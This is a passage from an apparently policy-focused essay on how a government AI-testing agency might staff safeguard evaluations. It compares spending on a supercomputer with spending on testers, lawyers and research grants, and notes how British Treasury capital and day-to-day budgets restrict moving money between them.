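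AI testing resembles both jobs. The prospect of a company job may encourage testers to look for spectacular jailbreaks, because finding one makes them more employable. Deciding whether a safeguard is good enough is more like granting a patent, because a lenient decision pleases the company and hardly anyone notices. An agency could let people who plan to leave try to break the safeguards, and have permanent staff, or officials who have agreed to wait before joining a company, judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

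### What else would the money buy?

The $80 million a year for a machine like Isambard-AI would also pay for any one of these:

- three more testing teams of 40 people, with their tokens and rented chips;
- seven or eight packages of outside technical help like the one that the European Commission offered in 2025;
- 320 lawyers and investigators at $250,000 each;
- 160 research grants of $500,000, for example to design the longer tasks that METR needs to measure the newest models.

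No government could find another 120 good testers quickly, so the first option would run into Lockwood's objection long before the money ran out. Lawyers are easier to hire, though they can't create powers that a legislature has refused to grant. The European Commission can already demand documents and fine companies for false answers, so a few dozen more people to write the demands and read the replies might achieve more there than a supercomputer. Grants can use experts who don't want to work for a government, but they take time to produce results.

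Ministers can't always choose freely between spending on computers and spending on staff. Britain's Treasury sets separate budgets for capital and day-to-day spending, and it restricts moving money from the capital budget to the day-to-day one. A minister who gives up a £225 million computer therefore can't simply spend the money on salaries.
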